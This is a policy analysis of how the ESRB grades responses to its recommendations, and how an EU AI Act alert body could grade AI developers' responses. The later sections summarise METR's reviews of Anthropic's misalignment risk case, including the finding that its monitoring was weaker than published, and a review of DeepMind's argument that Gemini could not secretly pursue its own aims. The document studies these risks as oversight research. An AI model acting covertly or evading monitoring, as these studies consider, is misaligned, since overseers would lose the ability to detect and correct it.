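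The number of accepted explanations also depends on whether the ESRB grades countries or individual authorities. The housing reports give each country one grade per request. On margin calls, the ESRB graded every relevant authority in a country separately. In Italy, it graded the central bank and the markets regulator "fully compliant" and accepted the pension and insurance supervisors' reasons for not acting. Counting by authority gives 40 acceptances, but there were only 21 countries in which no authority had acted.

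The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence that the ESRB would accept an explanation from an addressee that wants to ignore a known risk. The closest precedents are the seven or eight housing explanations, of which the ESRB accepted five.

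## How far can the grades be trusted?

The grades are a fairly good record of whether an addressee did what the ESRB asked or gave an acceptable reason for not doing it. They are a much weaker guide to whether a risk has fallen. An overall grade can also hide the refusal of an important request, and some published grades do not follow from the ESRB's own weights.

### Addressees supply most of the evidence

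Assessment teams work mainly from what addressees write about themselves. When the January 2026 team started work, eight of its 33 addressees had sent nothing. Some of the templates it had received lacked critical information, and the ESRB reported that follow-up questions caused substantial delays.

Some home authorities reported exchanges that turned out to be routine supervision, while other authorities failed to mention cooperation agreements they had signed. The team found such agreements in three groups of countries: 15 that had signed one together with the ECB, six outside the ECB's supervisory system that had signed one with it, and eight Nordic and Baltic countries. The confusion over exchanges worried the ESRB more, because such misunderstandings "risk undermining the credibility and reliability of the reporting process".

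The team caught the mislabelled exchanges because each exchange had two parties and both had to report it. If both had described a routine exchange as macroprudential, their accounts would have matched and the team might not have noticed. Most other statements in that assessment came from only one party. When an authority said it already had all the information it needed, nobody else was well placed to contradict it.

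Self-reporting matters less when the ESRB asks for a public rule, because an assessor can look up whether a legal limit on mortgages or a capital requirement exists. The ESRB also has its own indicators of housing risk. In 2023 the team could answer the Dutch government's explanation partly by citing the Dutch central bank's own financial stability report. Grades depend most on an addressee's honesty when they cover monitoring, cooperation or judgements about what an authority needs.

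Even then, addressees sometimes report evidence against their own position. FI, the Swedish supervisor, reported survey results that weakened its case for leaving the country's mortgage limits unchanged.

### Why did every dialogue end in an upgrade?

In January 2026, every addressee that entered the remedial dialogue ended with a better grade. No final grade on any request was below "largely compliant", so every provisional grade of "partially compliant" or worse had been raised. The addressees may have supplied missing facts, or the team may have given way to institutions that its members work with. The ESRB did not publish the provisional grades, the number of addressees involved or the new information, so outsiders cannot check individual cases.

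Under the written standards, a one-sentence explanation could raise an addressee's score from the lowest to the highest. Suppose a host authority had identified a foreign branch that mattered for financial stability but had not asked the home authority for information. If it gave no explanation, it was graded "non-compliant". If it stated that it already had all the information it needed, its inaction was graded "sufficiently explained".

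At least a dozen authorities had a relevant branch and made no request, so some of the upgrades may have happened this way. That would be evidence against the suspicion that the team yielded to pressure, because it would only have been applying its standards. But the upgrades would also be less impressive, because an authority that added the sentence had not changed its conduct.

The September 2023 assessment shows that teams do sometimes resist countries' arguments. The Netherlands took part in the dialogue, and Denmark got a further chance to explain itself afterwards, but the team still rejected both countries' reasons for not changing their mortgage limits.

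The same dialogue also worked as intended on another Danish request. To judge how well Denmark monitored housing risks, the team needed figures on how loans were distributed by size relative to the home's value and to the borrower's income. Denmark left these out of its first response but supplied them during the dialogue, and the ESRB gave Denmark's monitoring full marks for content. If the grade rose as a result, the increase would have rested on evidence that an assessor could examine.

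The ESRB could make the two kinds of upgrade easier to tell apart by publishing each provisional grade with a line on what changed. Some addressees would object to the publication of a low grade that resulted only from a misunderstanding. The ESRB would avoid that problem if it published only the number of upgrades and the reasons for them, without naming anyone. Readers could still see whether the upgrades were based on new evidence or a new declaration.

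### The Netherlands: a refusal inside a good grade

The Netherlands refused to lower its loan-to-value limit, and the team rejected its reasons. It was still "largely compliant" overall. With the values from the handbook, the grades and weights in the ESRB's 2023 report produce these scores:

| Request to the Netherlands | Content (3/4) | Proportionality (1/8) | Reporting (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
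| B(1): lower the loan-to-value limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| C: strengthen banks' capital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: reform housing and tax policies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three requests had equal weight, so the overall score was:

(0.125 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.71

This is well above the cut-off of 0.65. The Netherlands earned its only marks on the first request by sending its report on time, and it would have cleared the cut-off without them. An addressee that scores zero on one of three equally weighted requests and gets full marks on the other two averages 0.67, which is still above the cut-off. The Netherlands would have dropped to "partially compliant" only if the refused request had carried more than 40% of the weight.

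The handbook defines "largely compliant" as leaving only negligible requirements unmet. The unmet requirement here, the loan-to-value limit, was not negligible, since the team found that systemic risk in the Dutch housing market had increased over the previous few years. The label is therefore a poor description of the response, even though it matches the average.

Averages can also create a false impression of progress. In 2021 the Netherlands was "partially compliant". By 2023 it had done nothing more about the limit, but the team was now also assessing the request for housing and tax reforms. Without that request, its 2023 score would have been 0.56, still "partially compliant".

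For a similar reason, Denmark's grade fell from "largely compliant" in 2021 to "partially compliant" in 2023, although its grades for the two mortgage limits had not changed. Without the newly assessed request for structural reforms, its score would have been 0.71 and it would have kept the higher grade. The ESRB wrote in its summary that most addressees had taken further action and improved their overall grades, but according to its country chapters, only three of the six (Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands) had a higher grade than in 2021.

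The Dutch grade can be defended on the grounds that the Netherlands did much of what the ESRB had asked. In January 2022 it set a minimum for the risk weights that banks apply to mortgages. A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when a bank works out how much capital it must hold. The rule covered banks responsible for 92% of the country's bank mortgage lending, and the authorities expected it to raise those banks' average risk weight from about 8% to 13% or 14%. The minimum was higher for loans that were large relative to the home's value, so it addressed some of the same risk as a tighter limit on the size of those loans would have.

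But capital protects banks, not households. A family that owes more than its home is worth may cut its spending sharply, and the ESRB noted that this could prolong a housing slump. The capital rule was a partial substitute for the lower limit, but the overall grade makes it look nearly complete.

The ESRB publishes the grade for each request in the same report, so anyone who reads beyond the first table can easily find the refusal. It could also cap the overall grade at "partially compliant" whenever a team rejects an addressee's reasons for inaction. The cap would be too harsh if the refused request was minor, so the drafters would have to say in advance which requests it covered.

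### Denmark: grades that do not add up

Like the Netherlands, Denmark did nothing about its mortgage limits and failed to justify this. Yet the team graded the content of Denmark's response "materially non-compliant", worth 0.25, and that of the Netherlands "insufficiently explained", worth 0. The team gave Denmark the higher grade because it had at least assessed its housing risks.

A separate request, B(1), covered the assessment of those risks, and Denmark had already received full marks for content on it. Denmark therefore got some credit for the same work three times, once for the monitoring and once for each of the two limits it did not tighten. The general grading scale also has a label, "insufficiently explained", for an explanation that fails to justify inaction, which is what the team had found in Denmark's case.

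The overall grade for recommendation B is harder to explain, because the stated weights do not produce the "materially non-compliant" grade that the ESRB reported. The table shows three ways the team might have reached that grade.

| Possible method | Each of B(2) and B(3) | Recommendation B | Denmark overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the content of the two inactions at 0.25 and average the three parts | 0.25, materially non-compliant | 0.48, partially compliant | 0.64, partially compliant |
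| Score the content of the two inactions at 0 and average the three parts | 0.06, non-compliant | 0.35, materially non-compliant | 0.60, partially compliant |
| Grade recommendation B as a single request | 0.25, materially non-compliant | 0.25, materially non-compliant | 0.56, partially compliant |

Only the last method matches every published grade. It is also the one the ESRB most likely used, because the ESRB lists separate marks for the content, proportionality and reporting of recommendation B as a whole, and these give 0.25. But this method ignores the equal weights that the same report assigns to the three parts, and its result doesn't reflect Denmark's good monitoring. Denmark is "partially compliant" overall under each method, so the discrepancy did not change the grade that most readers will see.

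The marks for reporting may have mattered more. The ESRB gave Denmark half marks on all five requests because it had missed the deadline, but elsewhere in the chapter the ESRB states that Denmark's report on all five had arrived by the deadline, 31 October 2022. The report was probably on time but incomplete, since Denmark had at first given no answer about the two mortgage limits and apparently none about structural reforms.

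That would justify a lower mark for those requests, but it does not explain the lower mark for the request on banks' capital, where the ESRB describes no missing information. The Netherlands received full marks for its reporting on structural reforms even though it supplied some of the information only during the remedial dialogue.

Under the stated weights, full marks for reporting on the capital request, which carried one twenty-fourth of the total weight, would have been enough to raise Denmark's score from 0.64 to 0.66 and make it "largely compliant". If the team counted recommendation B as 0.25, the extra mark would not have changed the grade. The ESRB published the grades and weights in 2023 but not the scores, so readers cannot tell which calculation it used.

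Labels have also changed between assessments. The ESRB graded the Dutch refusal "non-compliant" in 2021 and "insufficiently explained" in 2023, though it said that its assessment of the content was unchanged. Both grades are worth 0. In 2021 the ESRB treated Sweden's response on mortgage limits as an action and graded it "partially compliant". In 2023 it accepted Sweden's reasons for leaving the limits alone and gave it a higher grade. This can be correct, because the grade depends on the evidence at the time, but someone who compared only the grades would think that Sweden had tightened its rules.

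These inconsistencies seem to come from a small team applying a complicated method to many requests, and do not suggest that the team favoured any country. Still, they make a one-grade difference between two countries, or between two years, weak evidence of a difference in conduct.

### Does compliance reduce the risk?

The ESRB grades whether addressees followed its recommendations, and a country can follow them while its housing market remains risky. In 2023 the ESRB graded Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden "fully compliant". All three had a "pronounced" level of household risk on the scoreboard the ESRB used, while Belgium, which received a lower grade, had a medium level. The ESRB found that vulnerabilities remained elevated in all six countries it graded.

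This gap is clearest for structural reforms, such as changes to property taxes and measures to build more homes. The 2023 team assessed only whether these reforms were going in the right direction, not whether they were complete or could reduce the risks enough.

Luxembourg received full marks for its reforms, although its own evidence showed that high household debt and excessive growth in house prices were still among the main threats to its financial stability. The Netherlands also received full marks, although one of its tax changes will not be complete until 2049. Its housing plan called for 100,000 new homes a year; 74,000 were built in 2022. The team acknowledged that the effects of the Dutch policies might not yet be visible.

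The team said Denmark's reforms were also going in the right direction, but judged them only "partially compliant". It considered them limited, particularly compared with what other countries had done. The criticism was sensible but stricter than the test the team had set itself. Comparing countries also makes a country's grade depend partly on which others are in the same assessment.

A country can also receive a high grade before its measure takes effect. Finland received full marks for a limit on borrowers' debt payments that took effect on 1 January 2023, two months after the review period ended. The team seems to have given credit for the decision itself, as it did when Denmark and Sweden announced higher capital requirements in advance. This is fair to the authorities, because banks need time to prepare for new rules, but it means that a high grade can reflect protection that has been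 promised and is not yet in place.

Full compliance also doesn't mean that the recommendation caused the action. Denmark and Sweden might have raised their countercyclical capital buffers without the ESRB. Denmark was graded fully compliant on capital for raising its buffer from 1% to 2.5% in two steps. This followed an existing strategy of its Systemic Risk Council, and the buffer covered risks across the financial system, including housing. Sweden raised its buffer to 2%, in line with FI's policy on the buffer's normal level.

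Grading addressees on what happens to the risk would create other problems. Annual growth in EU house prices slowed from 10.2% to 3.6% in the year to the end of 2022, as interest rates rose. Grading governments on house prices would have given them credit for a slowdown they mostly hadn't caused. The ESRB warned against treating the turn in the market as a reduction in vulnerabilities, many of which were structural. Authorities have much more control over their rules than over the housing market, so it is reasonable to grade them on the rules.

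A middle course is to assess whether the measures are strong enough for the risk, which can be done without waiting for a crash. The ESRB already does this in separate studies of housing markets. After it warned 18 countries about housing, all 18 tightened their measures. The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024) reports that later studies found the measures sufficient and appropriate in eight of those countries and inadequate in the other ten. If the ESRB had checked only whether countries had moved in the right direction, it might have approved of all 18.

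### What did the ESRB's own review find?

Those figures come from a report by a High-Level Group that the General Board had asked for advice on the ESRB's future. On compliance, the group looked at 24 recommendations and treated each grade given to an addressee as one observation. It found the following results:

| Result | Share of grades |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 61% |
| Largely compliant | 16% |
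| Partially compliant | 3% |
| Inaction sufficiently explained | 20% |

The group knew of only one case in which a jurisdiction had been non-compliant, on a recommendation about margin calls. The group concluded that "act or explain" works well.

The figures show only that the ESRB's assessors are usually satisfied. High compliance may mean that addressees take recommendations seriously, but it could equally result from undemanding requests, lenient grading or measures countries had already planned. To separate these explanations, the group would have needed to compare addressees with similar authorities that had received no recommendation, or to examine the grading itself.

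The statistics also have the same weakness as the overall grades. The ESRB explains that the group used overall grades for some recommendations and grades for individual requests for others. The Dutch response on the loan-to-value limit was graded "non-compliant" in 2021, yet the group counted only the case on margin calls as non-compliant. Presumably it used the Netherlands' overall grade, which hides the refusal. Recommendations had between one and 90 addressees, and each grade counted equally, so a recommendation with 90 addressees had 90 times the influence of one with a single addressee, however important that single response was.

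The group reasonably argued that the ESRB may have more influence than its compliance reports show. An authority that expects a recommendation may act early to avoid the embarrassment of receiving one, and the grades would never record this. A supervisor facing political resistance at home may also welcome a recommendation as support. However, the group gave no examples, and early action of this kind is difficult to distinguish from action the authority would have taken anyway.

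The reviewers knew the system well, but they were judging work for which they or their colleagues were responsible. Olli Rehn, who chaired the group, was the ESRB's First Vice-Chair. The other members were Stephen Cecchetti, a vice-chair of its scientific committee; Luis de Guindos, the ECB's Vice-President; and Pablo Hernández de Cos, who chaired the Advisory Technical Committee. That committee approves the assessment teams and their reports, and the group surveyed the committee's members for the review.

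None of the group's eight recommendations concerns the grading of responses. The group wanted better data, broader analysis of risk and clearer communication, and it asked the Secretariat to look for resources to shift to risk assessment. When the ESRB changed its rules of procedure in June 2025 to follow up on part of this advice, it left the compliance assessments as they were.

A more direct test would be to have assessors from outside the ESRB grade a sample of old responses using the original standards, without seeing the original grades. If they mostly gave the same grades, the ESRB could show that its grades depend on the responses rather than on who reads them. If they disagreed most about explanations for inaction, the ESRB would know to rewrite the standards for judging those explanations.

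## What happens now after experts raise an alert about an AI model?

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office must evaluate an alert from the scientific panel and decide within two weeks whether to act on it. It may decide to do nothing, and the rules on alerts do not require it to give the panel a reason. The rules also do not assign anyone to judge whether it decided well.

Under "act or explain", recipients of an ESRB recommendation must justify inaction, even though the ESRB cannot punish them. The AI Office is in nearly the opposite position, because it has been able to enforce the rules against developers since August 2026 but does not have to justify leaving its powers unused.

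### Raising an alert

The European Commission recruited the panel's 60 independent experts to advise national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The experts may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, Article 90 of the Act lets the panel issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for "systemic risk" in Article 51. Those conditions mainly concern how capable the model is, and meeting them brings extra duties for its developer. Article 90 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

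In an alert, the panel must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give its reasons, but it does not have to propose a remedy. An alert is therefore closer to an ESRB warning than to a recommendation, and outsiders have less to judge a response against.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for issuing an alert. Panel members can start preparing one at any time, without a request from the AI Office. A majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must then vote to issue it. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on an alert they started themselves would apparently be unpaid.

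The experts may also lack inside information. To obtain documents from a developer, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel and must show that the task is impossible without those documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. An alert may therefore have to rest on published research, the members' own work and evidence from public hearings.

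### Does the AI Office have to reply?

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. The Office can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel provides it, so a request can postpone the deadline.

For other requests, the regulation is stricter about refusals.

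| Request to the AI Office | Time limit | Reasons for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority asks for the panel's help | Two weeks | Required |
| The panel asks for information from a developer | Two weeks | Required |
| The panel issues an alert | Two weeks | Not mentioned |

The drafters may have left out the sentence about reasons by mistake. They seem to have reused their wording on requests for the article on alerts, which at one point refers to an alert as a "request". The omission may also have been deliberate, since regulators usually want to choose their own enforcement priorities.

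Confidentiality would be a weak justification for the omission. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the AI Office must give them reasons when it refuses an information request, even though such requests can involve trade secrets just as easily.

General EU law may fill part of the gap, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. But this duty is part of a person's right to good administration, and it is unclear whether an expert panel could use it to find out why an alert was closed. The panel could issue a new alert with better evidence, but without reasons it would have to guess what the AI Office had found lacking.

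Other institutions might not learn of the decision either. The AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it launches a measure, but it doesn't have to do so when it closes an alert. It must, however, report regularly to the Board on the panel's information requests and its decisions on them.

The panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The regulation doesn't expressly extend this duty to alerts or to the AI Office's decisions on them, so the panel could have issued an alert even if none has been published.

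The panel also depends on the Commission, the institution it alerts. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, provide the panel's secretariat. The Commission appoints the members for renewable two-year terms. A member who wants another term might be reluctant to complain publicly about a closed alert.

### What can the AI Office do to a developer?

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, three main powers over the developer of a general-purpose model:

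- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code.
- It can request that the developer meet its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that ignores one of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate a model, but the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if it then finds serious and substantiated cause for concern.

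If the AI Office launches a measure, three panel members advise the Commission on it. The developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. A developer's reasons are therefore examined at this stage, but neither Article 90 nor the implementing regulation sets a standard for judging them or provides for a published verdict.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

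The closest practice to grading a developer's reasons is voluntary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports in which it assesses, with reasons, how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports.

In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A misaligned model acts on aims that its developer did not intend.

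In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, given how it trained and tested its models, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment.

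Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

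This matters because developers keep making their models more capable, and an explanation based on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. METR's agreement would have been a better guide to future models if it had been based more on training and safeguards.

METR's verdict would also be hard to place on the ESRB's scale, where a team either accepts an explanation or refuses it. METR tended to accept Anthropic's conclusion but little of its argument. The ESRB faced a milder version of this problem when it judged Denmark's reasons for leaving its mortgage limits unchanged.

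### What did METR see?

METR based this review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as "relatively lightweight". They could assess Anthropic's reasoning and the evidence it chose to include, but could not check that evidence against the company's records.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report could therefore have formed too favourable a view of one of the main safeguards.

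In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Details of weak monitoring could well help an attacker, but readers also need them to judge whether the monitoring works. An assessor with access to the full text can partly resolve this conflict by reporting whether the withheld evidence supports or undermines the published conclusions, as METR did.

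Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not change its conclusions. A veto can still make reviewers more cautious before they write anything, although the severity of this review suggests that it had little such effect here.

METR had seen other kinds of evidence in earlier reviews. When it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. It also assessed the redactions against four criteria.

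In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed, and so would an assessor that could read only the developer's submission.

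METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. Outsiders can therefore see how its opinion changed, which they cannot do for the ESRB's grades because the provisional ones are unpublished.

### More access, but more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still remove confidential information.

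On 5 November, METR published two reports based on this kind of deep access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so agreeing that the risk was low did not settle whether a warning was due.

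The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have reached different conclusions from it, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the evidence.

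Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, had warned against relying on such judgements. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that developers' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wanted evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible instead, so that other scientists could form their own views and spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to developers. She accepted that some redactions are unavoidable.

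METR's closeness to AI companies is a concern. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cited METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubted that METR would meet the independence standards for financial auditors, and added that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

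METR has criticised Anthropic in its reviews, which is some evidence that it is not too friendly to the company, but this does not answer the objection that METR lacks authority. METR has access only as long as Anthropic consents, whereas the AI Office can demand documents and model access from a developer that does not want to provide them.

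## How could a body issuing AI alerts judge the responses?

Like the ESRB, a body that issues alerts about AI models could divide each alert into separate requests, state in advance what would satisfy them, and ask for reasons when a recipient does nothing. But it would have to work much faster than the ESRB, rely less on recipients' own reports, and give up the single overall grade. Proposals below that come from a published source are cited by name. The others are suggestions, and nobody has tried them together.

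An alert under the AI Act would produce two responses worth judging, one from the AI Office and one from the model's developer. The Office's response is easier to judge. The Office is a public authority, like the ESRB's addressees, so the scientific panel could judge its response in much the same way. The panel could record whether the Office used its powers and, if not, whether it gave an adequate reason, an inadequate one or none.

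### How do AI developers differ from financial authorities?

A financial authority that receives an ESRB recommendation usually has to contain a risk that others created. An AI developer has created the risk itself and may lose revenue if it restricts the model. It may still have good reasons for not acting, but assessors should ask for more evidence of those reasons than the ESRB asks of a central bank.

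A developer's conduct is also harder to observe, because its safeguards are largely private and can change quickly, whereas anyone can look up a legal limit on mortgages. The ESRB can often compare some 30 answers to the same request, but an alert about one model may have a single recipient. Assessors would then have no other answers to compare, so written criteria matter more.

Peer pressure would work differently among AI developers, since a rival may be pleased by a developer's bad grade. Because many companies want to look responsible, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) hope in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that public grades for companies' safety policies will start a "race to the top", but they do not test this. A bad grade might matter more to customers, insurers and regulators than to other developers.

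The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is in some ways a closer model than the ESRB. It has issued more than 13,000 safety recommendations since 1967, some of them to private companies. Like the ESRB, it cannot enforce them, as it tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. But many of its recommendations follow an accident, when investigators can show what went wrong. An AI alert may concern harm that has not happened yet, so a developer can more easily dispute that anything needs fixing.

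### What should the alert ask for?

Suppose a panel of experts suspects that a newly released model can break into company networks with little human help. It sends the developer an invented alert with three requests:

- let an outside evaluator test the model's hacking ability (30% of the weight)
- allow only vetted customers to use the model until the results are in (50%)
- report serious misuse to the panel every week (20%).

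The restriction on access is the central request, because only that one would reduce the danger straight away.

Under the AI Act, the information an alert must contain includes anything else the panel considers relevant (ai-act-law.eu). The panel could therefore probably add requests and grading criteria without a change in the law, but these would not bind the developer.

Vague requests are hard to grade. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. Two people separately answered 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the promises, about each company. Their first answers agreed in only 75.6% of the 480 cases, largely because the promises were ambiguous. One promise was to protect children, with no indication of what would be enough. Wang and colleagues recommend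 that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

For the central request in the invented alert, the criteria could look like this:

| Result | What the assessors have to find |
|---|---|
| Fully carried out | Within three days, only vetted customers can use the model, including through other companies' services. |
| Partly carried out | The developer has stopped accepting new customers, but existing ones keep their access without vetting. |
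| Not carried out | Unvetted customers can still sign up and use the model. |
| Reasons accepted | Evidence that the assessors have checked shows that the restriction would not reduce the danger, or would do more harm than good. |
| Reasons refused | The developer gives no reasons, or its reasons do not meet the standard above. |

The last row covers both missing and weak reasons, unlike some of the ESRB's standards. The table also gives no credit for promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a company lower for writing that it "may consider" a measure than for firmly committing to it. That distinction makes sense for a policy about future models, but after an alert's deadline, even a firm commitment should not count as taking the measure.

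The panel should publish or at least record the criteria before it sees the reply, so that nobody can fit them to a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, also calls for predefined criteria and suggests that auditors register their questions and standards for success before they know the results.

### Who should assess the response?

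Other developers understand the technology best, but they would make poor assessors. They could gain from a competitor's bad grade, or could grade the competitor leniently because they expect a similar alert themselves. The developer being assessed would also have good reason to keep technical details from them.

Independent experts avoid this rivalry but may lack access or experience. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares the kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. The four largest accounting firms scored highly for experience with compliance reviews and for handling sensitive information, but poorly for knowledge of advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR scored the opposite way, although METR has since gained experience by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.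 Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, but warn that shared responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable.

For the invented alert, a small team could include a technical evaluator, an experienced auditor and a network security specialist. One of them should be answerable for the result. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want to move away from letting companies pay their own auditors, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The body issuing the alert should therefore choose the assessors and, if it can find the money, pay them.

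Unlike the ESRB, a body issuing AI alerts should have different people draft an alert and grade the responses, since experts who have publicly raised an alarm may want to be proved right. The drafters could still explain to the colleagues doing the grading what the alert meant. The EU's panel has 60 members, so it could probably do this except on subjects that only a few of them know well.

### What evidence is enough?

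Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four groups: how a company is organised, what its procedures are, what its staff do in practice, and what its technical systems show. Organisation charts and board minutes are the easiest to share but reveal little about whether anyone follows the rules.

The right evidence depends on the request. To check the restriction on access, assessors could try to open an ordinary account and then examine the developer's access logs. For the outside evaluation, they could ask the evaluator which version it tested and whether the developer withheld anything. Incident reports are harder to check because the developer chooses what to include, but assessors could compare them with a random sample of internal records and with customers' reports. The ESRB's most successful check on self-reporting was similar, in that it asked both parties about the same exchange.

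Interviews can fill some of the gaps, although employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or have money at stake in a release. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and anonymous ways to report concerns.

Assessors need to question the argument as well as the data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that a model would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One bad change to a trusted system was enough, without any concealment. An assessor who had checked only the model's test results would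 have missed the weakness in this premise.

Some evidence will have to stay secret. Barrett and colleagues propose that a developer at least state that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. An alert body should draw such inferences only about the specific point the missing evidence would have settled. If the developer will not show its access logs, for example, assessors could assume that the restriction is not in force, but not that the company is hiding attacks.

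### How quickly should everyone respond?

The ESRB's twelve months would be far too long for a model that is already in use. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, waits 270 days before it marks a recommendation as having received no response. Even the NTSB's normal deadline of 90 days for a first reply, or 30 days for urgent recommendations, would often be too slow.

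The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about a complete alert, so assessors would need to reach a first view within that time to be useful to it. A possible timetable for an urgent alert is:

| Days after the alert | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 | The developer reports whether it has taken any temporary measure requested and, if not, gives its reasons. |
| 7 | It sends its full response and evidence. |
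| 10 | The assessors send it provisional grades. |
| 13 | The developer corrects errors, adds evidence or changes its conduct. |
| 21 | The assessors settle the final grades. |

This would work only if the developer received the alert at the same time as the AI Office, which the current rules do not require. An outside evaluation could also take longer than three weeks, so at this stage the assessors would grade whether the developer had commissioned one and given the evaluator what it needed.

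The timetable is too short for a full safety review. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review, with six people each working roughly one day a week. Working full time, the same team would have needed nearly three weeks, not counting time for the developer to answer. To save time, they suggest rejecting a safety argument early if essential information is missing and asking for that information before continuing the review. The assessors of an alert could likewise reject an incomplete explanation on day 10 without examining every test behind it.

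A quick verdict is more likely to be wrong, so every recipient should have a right of reply, whatever its provisional grade. The final record should include the provisional and final grades and a short reason for any difference. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit records to include the company's objections, where appropriate, and how the auditors dealt with them. If details of the alert could help attackers, the panel could publish only the results until the danger has passed.

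### What should a developer that declines have to explain?

A body issuing AI alerts can turn the four tests suggested by the ESRB's housing decisions into questions for a developer. The last three questions below draw on Barrett and colleagues and on the NTSB's practice of accepting other ways to reach the same goal.

- **Does your reason concern the danger in the alert?** Lost sales do not make a model safer. Harm to people who depend on it may count, if you have weighed that harm against the danger.
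- **What evidence supports it, and who outside the company has checked that evidence?**
- **Does the evidence apply to the model people are using now?** It should cover the same version, with the same tools and safeguards.
- **What does it add to what the experts knew when they issued the alert?**
- **What are you doing instead?**
- **How long will your explanation hold, and what finding would overturn it?**
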